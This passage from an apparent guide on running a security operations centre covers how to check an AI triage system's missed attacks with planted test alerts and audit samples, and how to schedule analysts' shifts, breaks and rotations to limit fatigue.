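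The block leaves analysts less time for other flagged alerts. If they ignore those alerts during their blocks, handling them takes up half of the remaining time, and by the earlier formula the average wait rises from about seven minutes to 10. The SOC can limit the delay by staggering the blocks so that most of the team is always available, and by having analysts interrupt their blocks for the most dangerous types of alert.

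A SOC can test whether the benefit is worth three minutes. Half of the analysts could do manual blocks for several weeks while the other half don't, and then the two halves would swap. The SOC would compare how many planted test alerts analysts catch outside the blocks under each arrangement. If the gain were as large as in the simulator, about 50 test alerts per arrangement would give a four-in-five chance of detecting it. For the same chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%, the SOC would need about 150 per arrangement.

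## Measuring detection with planted test alerts and audits

A SOC that introduces blocks of manual work or a better screen needs to know whether its analysts now catch more attacks. The figures that SOCs usually collect can't show this. Suppose two analysts review cleared alerts. One approves every verdict without looking, and the other examines each alert with the verdict hidden and does as well as the control group in Microsoft's phishing trial.

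| Measure | Approves everything | Examines each alert |
|---|---|---|
| Time per alert | A few seconds | 10 minutes |
| Agreement with the AI | 100% | 65% |
| Correct decisions | 99.97% | 65% |
| Attacks caught | 0% | 83% |

The careless analyst looks better on every measure but the last, and the SOC can't calculate that one unless it knows which alerts were attacks. Rewarding disagreement with the AI wouldn't help, because an analyst could earn the reward by overruling verdicts at random.

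In Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead*, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that speed targets push analysts to dismiss alerts as false positives. Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* reports that counting detection rules does similar damage, because people then write as many rules as they can. Expel's *How can SOC performance metrics be misleading?* describes an analyst who led shifts and was one of the team's strongest, but looked weak when judged by average response time.

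According to Chismon, the only measure that shows a SOC is working is whether it detects and responds to attacks in time. But attacks seldom get past an organisation's other defences, so Chismon recommends simulating them.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have the same problem, since a screener may never see a real bomb. The fictional threats in the earlier studies of screeners come from a system called threat image projection, which adds them to the X-ray images of 1–4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again with the fictional threat removed from the image; otherwise, staff search the bag.

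The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports tie rewards or penalties to that rate (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025). Neil, Thomas and Baker (2007) proposed a similar test for people who watch security cameras, in which a system would randomly superimpose threats on the live video.

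### Whether planted threats improve detection

Planted threats make targets less rare, and people can see from the feedback what they missed. Either effect could help them find real threats, but estimates of the benefit vary between experiments.

The most encouraging results come from sonar. In *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection*, Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) added artificial signals with feedback in four experiments and confirmed the results in a fifth with trained operators. People detected targets much faster, and the benefit generally grew with time on watch. They also looked at the display more, were more willing to report a target and were better at detecting one. False alarms rose modestly. The higher signal rate did not explain the whole gain, so the feedback may have mattered too. However, sonar operators wait a long time for weak signals,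 so their work is closer to monitoring in a quiet SOC than to working through a full queue.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. The students got no feedback on the 250 ordinary displays, one in ten of which contained a T. Some students also saw 50 extra displays scattered among the ordinary ones, all with a T and followed by feedback. The others saw 50 extra displays in a single block, half of them with a T. Both methods raised the hit rate on ordinary displays without a significant rise in false alarms.

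In later experiments, Becker and colleagues had people search for two kinds of target. The benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays, and seemed to come from people expecting more targets, not just from feedback. A SOC that plants only AnyDesk alerts may therefore improve its analysts' detection of those alerts and little else. The extra displays also raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, an increase most SOCs could not match.

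Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found less benefit. They compared two ways of spending the same effort on simulated scans:

- Two people read every image, and a third settled disagreements.
- One person read each image, and the effort saved went into extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

The extra targets seem to have increased both hits and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity (d′). Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. But they compared the extra targets with double reading, so a single reader might still do better with extra targets than without them. A looser criterion could also be useful in the cleared pile, where analysts are likely to be too strict, if tier 2 can handle the additional escalations.

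Even false feedback can loosen people's criterion for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, describes an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues told people they had missed targets that were never there. Such feedback can improve the detection of rare targets, but a SOC that used it would lose its analysts' trust as soon as one of them checked a supposed miss.

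None of these experiments compared airports that use threat image projection with airports that don't. The case that it helps screeners find real bombs is plausible but indirect.

### How well planted threats measure detection

Better evidence that planted threats measure detection comes from Buser and colleagues, who analysed nearly 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners over four years at one airport. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners whose hit rate on artificial threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

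Screeners caught 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than for artificial threats. Scores on artificial threats are therefore more useful for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real attacks a team would catch.

The scores also became less informative as the average hit rate approached 90%, because most screeners then had similar results. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

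Some fake threats are easy to recognise from the start. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on images from a working airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to find. They estimate that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

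This distortion is small. The flaws were more common when the system projected a threat image onto loose items in a tray than into a packed bag. A planted alert may likewise be easier to recognise on a machine with little other activity.

### Tests in SOCs

In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) built software that injects artificial attacks into the network traffic a SOC monitors. The analysts don't know when the attacks will occur. The software then checks their reports against the known addresses of the attacker and victim. The idea comes from LIGO, an observatory that injects artificial gravitational waves to check whether it can detect real ones.

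In one experiment, 124 students worked in small teams for 50 minutes to find two attacks in recorded university traffic. Some teams had the standard detection rules. The researchers turned off 14% of the active rules for the others, mainly ones about policy violations that didn't matter to the university. Of the teams with all the rules, 57% reported at least one attack, compared with 71% of the teams with fewer rules. The difference was clearest for the attack that raised only one serious alert, where the odds of reporting it were three times as high with fewer rules.

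The method can therefore detect the effect of a small change in a SOC. But the students knew there would be at least one attack and faced no penalty for reporting harmless activity, so their results are a poor guide to how many attacks working analysts would catch. Rosso and colleagues also did not test whether planted attacks keep analysts attentive over weeks or months.

Many organisations already test their SOC with a red team, which attacks their systems covertly, as a real intruder would. Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact* recommends measuring how long the organisation takes to detect, contain and evict the team. In a purple-team exercise, attackers and defenders work together openly. Chismon says this often gives a SOC better value, because the attackers can test more attack paths if they don't have to hide. But a purple-team exercise can't measure everyday attention,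 because the analysts know an attack is coming.

Red-team exercises can reveal attacks that raise no alert, which planted alerts can't do. A SOC that runs only a few exercises a year can't track attention from month to month with them, but it can use them, as airports use covert tests, to check whether scores on planted alerts reflect performance against more realistic attacks.

Regulators have begun to suggest testing human reviewers too. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information, as a way to ensure that they review AI decisions meaningfully.

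### Planting alerts in the example SOC

The example SOC can examine 140 cleared alerts a day. If it uses five of those examinations for planted attacks, an average of one per analyst, and five for harmless test alerts, it could proceed as follows.

1. Start from a past false alarm. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a collection of test incidents for AI investigators, converts false alarms into attacks by replaying real attack actions in the same setting. For AnyDesk, the SOC could recreate an old help desk session in a test environment and add a connection from an outside address 12 minutes after it ended. The logs must show the connection too, or an analyst who searches them will discover the test.
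2. Run each attack through the AI, and use those that it wrongly clears, since attacks that it recognises may be easier for people as well. Past attacks that the AI missed are another good source.
3. Make a harmless version of some alerts by leaving out the attack. An analyst who escalates 75% of the attacks and 75% of the harmless versions has a d′ of zero. The airport system that Buser and colleagues studied could not provide a proper false-alarm rate, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid.
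4. Give every review the same small chance of being a planted attack, as in the manual blocks. An analyst would then get none on about 36% of days and more than one on others.
5. Hide the AI's verdict until the analyst has decided. Then reveal that the alert was a test and show the evidence that settles it.
6. Record the decision, the time of day and the fact that decided it. Rosso and colleagues' software could tell that students had named the right addresses, but not whether they understood the attack.
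7. Keep the test out of the real response. A marker that analysts can't see should stop playbooks from acting on it and tier 2 from receiving it. It should also exclude the test from customer reports and from the AI's training data. Someone outside the queue needs a list of active tests and the power to cancel them during a real incident.

The SOC could also plant attacks that the AI flags, to see whether analysts dismiss them along with the false alarms. It should score these separately. Attacks planted in the manual blocks should also have their own score, because analysts expect to find some there.

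### Risks of planted alerts

Five planted attacks in 140 reviews raise the prevalence of attacks from about 0.03% to 3.6%, a hundredfold increase. Analysts may catch more of the tests because attacks are now less rare. If the SOC keeps planting alerts, analysts should also catch more of the real attacks that resemble the tests. If it stops after a month, that month's score will probably overstate detection for the rest of the year.

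Analysts may learn to recognise the tests by an unusual account name or a machine with no history. After revealing each test, the SOC can ask them whether they had suspected it, and compare the catch rates for suspected and unsuspected tests. It should retire tests that most of the team has seen, since analysts talk to each other.

Analysts could also mistake a real attack for a test, so they should treat every alert as real until it is revealed to be a test. If no reveal appears after an escalation, the normal response begins. Airport screeners may make a related mistake, assuming a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contained no artificial threat.

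The ten tests take 100 minutes a day, about 4% of the analysts' time. A test that reaches tier 2 by mistake could waste an hour there, and one that triggers a playbook could lock out a real employee.

Secret testing could damage trust, and it probably isn't necessary. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the extra targets, and the volunteers still became more willing to report targets. A SOC can explain the programme to its analysts without saying which alerts are tests, and can promise not to punish anyone for a few misses.

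Scoring individual analysts reliably takes a lot of data. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. Reaching that level took an average of 214 artificial threats per screener. At one planted attack per working day, an analyst would need about ten months to see that many. Analysts may differ from each other more or less than screeners do, so a SOC would need to check the required number on its own data.

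### How many tests a SOC needs

If analysts catch 15 of 20 planted attacks, the hit rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 89%. The team could be missing anywhere from one in nine such attacks to nearly half. Luck also strongly affects a single analyst's score. An analyst who catches 75% of attacks on average will catch 12 or fewer out of 20 about one time in ten.

To find out whether detection has changed between two periods, the SOC needs enough tests in each. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two hit rates and p̄ their average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tests in each period is about

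[1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Fall in hit rate | Tests in each period | Days at five a day |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 50% | 39 | 8 |
| 80% to 60% | 82 | 16 |
| 80% to 70% | 293 | 59 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,094 | 219 |

The example SOC could notice a collapse in its detection rate within about two weeks, but would need about two months in each period to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. These estimates hold only if the tests are equally difficult in both periods. The SOC should therefore draw the tests for both periods at random from the same pool, or it may mistake a harder set of tests for a drop in its analysts' attention.

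### Audit samples

An audit sample is a selection of cleared alerts that people re-examine to estimate how many attacks the AI misses. Suppose analysts examine 300 randomly chosen cleared alerts and find no attacks. Even if 1% of cleared alerts were attacks, a sample of that size would contain none about 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with that rate, which would mean 29 missed attacks a day. The AI correctly flags nine attacks a day, so its hit rate could be as low as 9 out of 38, or 24%.

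In general, if a sample of n alerts contains no attacks, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/n.

| Alerts examined, no attacks found | Highest plausible error rate | Missed attacks a day | Lowest plausible AI hit rate | Days at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 29 | 24% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.9 | 76% | 60 |
| 8,700 | 0.034% | 1 | 90% | 174 |

The example AI misses one attack a day, so a sample of 8,700 would contain three missed attacks on average. The SOC is therefore very unlikely to get the result in the last row, where the sample contains none.

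An audit is also unlikely to catch an attack on the day it happens. If one of the day's 2,900 cleared alerts is a missed attack, a random sample of 100 has a 3.4% chance of including it.

In its guidance, the ICO asks organisations to document the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable error. A SOC should also decide in advance which audit results would lead it to stop the AI from closing a type of alert, so that it isn't tempted to explain those results away.

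### Sampling by risk

After setting aside ten reviews for tests, the example SOC has 130 left for live alerts. Suppose 290 of the 2,900 cleared alerts are of high-risk types, such as new administrator accounts, and that half of the AI's misses are among them. Analysts could examine 80 of those 290 and 50 of the other 2,610. The chance that they examine the day's missed attack is then

0.5 × 80/290 + 0.5 × 50/2,610 ≈ 15%

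If the 130 alerts were drawn at random from the whole pile, the chance would be 4.5%. Sampling by risk therefore triples the chance in this example and concentrates on attacks that could do the most harm. But if the SOC is wrong and none of the misses are among the high-risk types, the chance falls to 1.9%. This is a good reason to keep a random sample of everything else, especially because attackers may learn which types people check.

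A risk-based sample needs weighting before it can give an overall error rate. Each high-risk alert examined represents about 3.6 cleared alerts, while each ordinary one represents about 52. Suppose analysts find three missed attacks in 30 days, all among the high-risk types. Dividing three by the 3,900 alerts examined gives 0.077%, but the weighted estimate is only about 0.013%. Even that could be too low, because finding no missed attacks among the 1,500 ordinary alerts examined is still consistent with an error rate of 0.2% for ordinary alerts, or about five missed attacks a day.

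### Combining tests and audits

The SOC knows which planted alerts are attacks, so it can use them to measure how often analysts recognise one. A random audit of alerts the AI has cleared finds an attack only if the AI cleared it and a reviewer then recognises it, so the result depends on both the AI and the reviewers. If p is the share of cleared alerts that are attacks and h is the reviewers' hit rate, the audit will find attacks in about p × h of the alerts examined.

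Planted alerts provide an estimate of h. Suppose reviewers find two attacks in a random sample of 3,000 cleared alerts, and catch 75% of planted attacks. The best estimate of p is

(2 / 3,000) / 0.75 ≈ 0.09%

or about 2.6 missed attacks a day. With only two attacks found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 9. It could be higher still if real misses are harder to recognise than the tests.

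The combination of results also suggests where to look for the problem.

| Planted attacks | Attacks found by audit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts catch most | Few | The AI probably misses few attacks, if the sample is large enough |
| Analysts catch most | Many | The AI is missing attacks that people can recognise |
| Analysts catch few | Few | The audit reveals little, because reviewers may have missed attacks too |
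| Analysts catch few | Many | The AI is missing attacks, probably more than the audit found |

An assessor who sees only a clean audit can't tell the first row from the third. Before accepting the audit as evidence that the AI is accurate, the assessor should ask how many planted attacks the same reviewers caught under the same conditions.

When an audit finds a missed attack, the SOC should check whether other alerts from the same attack reached an analyst, as they did for nearly all the misses at Sophos. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) likewise counts wrongly closed alerts separately from attacks left with no alert. If no other alert reached an analyst, the SOC should search for similar attacks among the AI's earlier closures and add the case to its test alerts.

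## Scheduling shifts, breaks and rotation, and detecting fatigue

The example SOC's budget of 240 examinations a day assumes that five analysts each work eight hours without a break. Nobody can keep that up, but every break or handover leaves less time to examine cleared alerts, so a manager needs to know which breaks and handovers are worth the lost time. Most of the evidence comes from students, airport screeners and other shift workers, because researchers have rarely tested schedules on security analysts.

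### How long to monitor without stopping

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits screeners at European airports to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. This limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

This limit is a precaution with little research behind it. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, gave screeners an hour of simulated baggage screening. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Performance did not decline in either group, although the group with breaks felt less distressed.

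In the four-month airport study, screeners could work for up to 60 minutes, but the average session lasted 35. Fifteen of the screeners answered a survey afterwards. On average, they said it became hard to continue after 39 minutes and that the ideal length was 32. Buser and colleagues consider 30 to 40 minutes feasible for most screeners.

Detection in that study fell only at high load. Analysts who examine each alert in full work far more slowly than screeners, so an hour on the queue is a reasonable starting point for them. For analysts who mostly read and approve the AI's verdicts, 30 to 40 minutes would be safer.

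### What counts as a break

The clearest experiments on rest are in *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015). In the larger one, 521 students watched small ovals flash on a screen, 50 a minute, and pressed a key when an oval appeared slightly further from the centre than usual. After three and a half minutes, the researchers interrupted them for 1.76 minutes. Some students rested while a countdown showed how much of the break was left. Others did a different task or continued with the same one.

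The table gives the students' average sensitivity just before and just after the interruption, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| During the interruption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.860 | 0.913 |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 |
| Watching for a rare letter | 0.867 | 0.871 |
| Remembering positions of dots | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Same task | 0.874 | 0.831 |

Only the improvement after rest and the decline when the task stayed the same were statistically clear. The overall order matches depletion theory, since the tasks least like the main one did the least harm. A smaller experiment with 266 students also found that sensitivity rose after rest and fell with continuous work.

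This suggests that an analyst who leaves the alert queue to read email isn't fully resting. But the whole task took about seven minutes, and the researchers measured performance for less than two minutes after the break. The results therefore can't show how long a break's benefit would last in a shift.

Helton and Russell also point out that a break of unknown length can become another period of watching. An analyst who listens for urgent alerts during lunch is still watching, so somebody else has to cover the queue.

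Evidence from longer and more realistic tasks is less encouraging. In *Face matching in a long task*, where people compared photographs of faces, neither enforced rest nor moving to another desk maintained accuracy. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2023), in *Take a break*, studied 45 breast-screening specialists who each read 40 cases in about 106 minutes. Those who had a break rated their fatigue at 33% on average, and those who didn't rated it at 44%. The review *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* describes the literature on how long people can work without a break as often contradictory, perhaps because the jobs differ so much.

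Breaks are still worth having because they make people feel better, and they may keep detection from declining at busy times. It may not matter much whether analysts rest or exercise during a break. *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* found that the two restored vigilance about equally well.

### Twelve-hour shifts

Many SOCs use 12-hour shifts because they need only two handovers a day and give people more days off. The closest research is on control-room and industrial workers. In 1993, Roger Rosa and Michael Bonnet reported on a natural gas utility that had switched from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts. Ten months after the change, workers were still less alert and did worse on performance tests in the extra hours, and they slept less during the working week.

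Longer shifts also appear to carry a higher risk of accidents and errors. Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker pooled several studies in 2003 and estimated that the risk of injury or accident was about 27% higher on 12-hour shifts than on 8-hour ones. In 2004, Ann Rogers and colleagues reported that hospital nurses were about three times as likely to make an error when they worked 12.5 hours or more. However, the nurses recorded their own errors, and some may have stayed late because the day was already going badly.

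None of these workers triaged alerts, and a missed attack is a different kind of failure from an injury. A SOC can use its planted attacks to check whether its own analysts do worse late in the shift. If it planted five a day, spread evenly over 12-hour shifts, fewer than two a day would fall in the last four hours of a shift, so it would take about five weeks to detect a drop in the share caught from 80% to 60%. Until it has that result, a SOC with 12-hour shifts should schedule reviews of cleared alerts in the first eight hours, because cleared alerts are the easiest to approve without looking.

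### Night and early-morning work

The best study of night work again comes from an airport. In *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues (2024) analysed about four million decisions by 1,437 screeners, including 82,251 on artificial threats. They compared shifts that started from midnight to 3 a.m., from 3 to 6 a.m., and from 6 to 8 a.m.

Screeners caught about 95% of the artificial threats, with no significant difference between shifts. The false alarm rate averaged about 14%. It was 0.31 percentage points higher on night shifts and 0.45 points higher on early-morning shifts than on standard morning shifts. The example SOC reviews 140 cleared alerts a day, so either increase would add less than one needless escalation a day.

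These screeners had favourable conditions. They typically screened for about 20 minutes before changing position, and the airport considered their preferences when it set their hours. They could work at most three such shifts in a row before a mandatory 48-hour break. The study is therefore little reason for confidence in an analyst working alone at 4 a.m., ten hours into a shift.

Researchers disagree about how many nights in a row are best. Some studies find that the body clock adapts and performance recovers over consecutive nights. But in Folkard and Tucker's analysis, accident risk was about 6% higher on the second night than on the first, 17% higher on the third and 36% higher on the fourth. People may adapt and still build up a sleep shortage. Night work also carries risks to health and family life, another reason to limit it.

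A sensible compromise is two or three nights in a row, followed by at least two days off. Many researchers recommend rotating shifts forward, from mornings to evenings to nights. An organisation with offices in several time zones can avoid most night work by passing the queue between them, but analysts may lose track of an investigation at each handover.

### Analysts' hours, burnout and changes of role

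The best-known figures on security staff come from a 2013 US Air Force report by Wayne Chappelle and colleagues. According to Guidetti and colleagues, active-duty cyber defenders worked 51 hours a week, and the work produced clinically significant stress and burnout. An article by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the Air Force research as finding that shift work, changes of shift and hours worked all contributed.

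Surveys of civilians suggest that the problem is widespread, but they measure different things. *A Roadmap to Address Burnout in the Cybersecurity Profession* (2025) reports that nearly 46% of security leaders were considering leaving their jobs. Nobles (2025) cites a figure that 85% of security professionals report fatigue and stress. The first figure is about managers, the second covers everything from an ordinary tiring week to a serious illness, and neither measures how many attacks exhausted analysts miss.

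Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues spent six months studying a corporate SOC from the inside for *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015), then checked their explanation against field notes from a university SOC. They traced burnout to a cycle in which managers give little authority to analysts they consider unskilled, who then do only routine work, have few chances to learn and so remain unskilled. Microsoft notes in its summary of the model that creativity suffers when tasks don't vary.

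If this is right, shorter shifts alone won't prevent burnout. Analysts also need work they can learn from, such as investigating an incident or fixing a detection rule that wastes their time. AI triage could free time for this work, but it could also leave analysts with only verdicts to approve.

The study explains what happened in two SOCs but did not test whether rotating analysts between roles would help. A SOC could try moving each analyst from triage to investigation or rule-tuning for a few weeks at a time. Daily changes would probably be too disruptive, because investigations often last longer than a shift.

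### Detecting lapses as they happen

A schedule can't prevent every lapse in attention, so researchers have looked for physical signs of lapses. McIntire and colleagues had 20 defenders wear eye trackers during a simulated cyber task. As the defenders' detection declined over 40 minutes, they blinked more often and for longer, their eyes were closed more of the time, and the size and movement of their pupils changed.

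All of these measures changed with time on the task, and so did performance, so elapsed time alone would have predicted some of the decline. To be useful, an eye tracker has to identify when a particular analyst is losing attention, but *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting Single Subject Performance from Eye Metrics* (Torres and Brewer) describes the established evidence as applying to groups. Pupils also respond to light, so switching from a dark console to a white web page could distort the measurements.

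At Edith Cowan University in Australia, Oliver Guidetti used a wearable brain scanner on network defenders during two versions of a simulated security task. The university's announcement reports a specific brain response to each version and says these responses corresponded to whether people became better or worse at detecting threats. It gives no sample size or accuracy, and the paper it cites is the review of earlier tasks. If the difficulty stayed constant in one version and increased in the other, as in the versions Guidetti and colleagues tested elsewhere, the scanner may have detected the difference in difficulty rather than a loss of attention.

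Console logs need no extra equipment and can show that an analyst closed an alert in 20 seconds or never opened the connection record. But the mammogram specialists became much faster over a session without missing more cancers, so speed alone is a poor indicator of fatigue. Skipped evidence is more useful because it identifies a particular alert that may need another look, whatever the analyst's reason for skipping it.

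None of this research establishes how often such a system would raise a false warning in a SOC. The table shows the false warnings to expect over seven hours at a console if each check wrongly reports a lapse 5% or 1% of the time. The intervals between checks are assumptions.

| Method | Checks in a shift | False warnings at 5% | False warnings at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracker, every minute | 420 | 21 | 4 |
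| Brain scanner, every five minutes | 84 | 4 | 1 |
| Console log, every alert examined | 36 | 2 | Fewer than 1 |

Suppose an analyst loses attention in five of those 420 minutes, and the eye tracker detects four. If it also gave false warnings in 5% of the remaining minutes, only 4 of its about 25 warnings would be right. Analysts would soon ignore these warnings along with their other mostly false alarms.

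A short test before work avoids most of this problem. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest a three-minute reaction test by Mathias Basner and Joshua Rubinstein, which predicted changes in baggage-screening performance during a simulated night shift. With a false-positive rate of 5%, one test per shift would give a false warning about once in 20 shifts. The test can identify an analyst who arrives exhausted, but it can't detect lapses in attention later in the shift.

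### Privacy and employment law

Eye and brain measurements can reveal illness, medication or a bad night's sleep. Analysts might reasonably fear that their employer will use the results to justify dismissing them, and people who feel watched may put effort into looking alert.

The law on detecting fatigue at work varies by country. EU data protection law allows employers to process health data only on narrow grounds, and regulators doubt that employees can freely consent when their employer asks. The EU AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under recital 18, fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion, so a drowsiness warning probably falls outside the ban, but a system that infers boredom or frustration might not.

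In Germany, a works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, which could include console logs. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical examinations of employees, which might include brain scans, to those that are job-related and necessary for the business.

Employers also have to consider less intrusive methods. In 2024, the UK's ICO ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record attendance, partly because alternatives such as ID cards were available. A SOC also has alternatives, such as planting test alerts or using its logs to reopen alerts that someone closed without the necessary evidence. If the SOC does try fatigue warnings, only the analyst should see them, and the system should not keep the underlying measurements.

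### Caffeine and brain stimulation

Caffeine helps tired people stay alert. In a 2010 Cochrane review of its use by shift workers, Katharine Ker and colleagues found 13 trials, but only two measured errors. People made fewer errors with caffeine than with a placebo. Most of the trials simulated shift work, often with young volunteers, so the size of the benefit at work is uncertain.

Caffeine can also make the next shift worse by shortening the sleep before it. Christopher Drake and colleagues reported in 2013 that 12 people lost more than an hour of sleep after taking 400 milligrams, roughly four cups of coffee, even when they took it six hours before bed. A night analyst should therefore have coffee early in the shift.

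Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak electric current through the scalp. In 2014, McIntire and colleagues kept 30 service members awake overnight and found that stimulation maintained vigilance for longer than caffeine gum did. Each group had only about ten people, all short of sleep. This is far too little evidence for an employer to offer stimulation to rested analysts, let alone require it.

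### One day's roster for the example SOC

Suppose two of the five analysts start at 07:00, two at 15:00 and one at 23:00. In each pair, one person handles flagged alerts for an hour while the other does planned work or rests, and then they swap. The table shows the schedule of one analyst on the morning shift.

| Time | Work | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Handover and log (10 minutes), manual block of four alerts (40), break (10) | Simulator experiments give mixed support for manual work; its length is a judgement |
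| 08:00 | Flagged alerts, with reviews of cleared alerts in between | Airport screeners kept up detection for an hour at ordinary loads |
| 09:00 | Break (10), investigation with tier 2 (40), feedback (10) | Fieldwork on burnout supports variety; the amount is a judgement |
| 10:00 | Flagged alerts and reviews | As at 08:00 |
| 11:00 | Meal (30), three reviews of cleared alerts (30) | Laboratory experiments support complete rest; the timing is a judgement |
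| 12:00 | Flagged alerts and reviews | As at 08:00 |
| 13:00 | Break (10), manual block (40), one review (10) | A second block is a judgement |
| 14:00 | Flagged alerts and reviews, then handover at 15:00 | As at 08:00 |

The reviews include the planted tests and the audit sample. Swapping every hour gives analysts real breaks, because a colleague covers the queue. The drawback is a slower response. If flagged alerts arrive evenly through the day, the analyst on the queue is busy about 70% of the time, and an alert waits 23 minutes on average by the earlier formula. The other analyst should therefore still interrupt planned work for the most dangerous types of alert.

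The night analyst would have about 33 flagged alerts, or five and a half hours of work, and nobody to take over, so someone from tier 2 has to be on call during breaks. Analysts should take turns working the night shift because it has no manual block.

With this roster, the SOC examines about 72 cleared alerts a day, including those in the manual blocks, instead of 140. If it keeps the same mix of high-risk and ordinary types, its chance of examining the day's missed attack falls from 15% to about 7%. Breaks account for 30 of the lost examinations, and investigation, handovers and spare time at night account for most of the rest.

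Two more analysts on planned work would restore the original number. If the SOC can't hire them, it should accept the smaller sample and keep the breaks. Without breaks, analysts may hurry through alerts to save effort, and the SOC would learn less from each examination even though it counted more of them.
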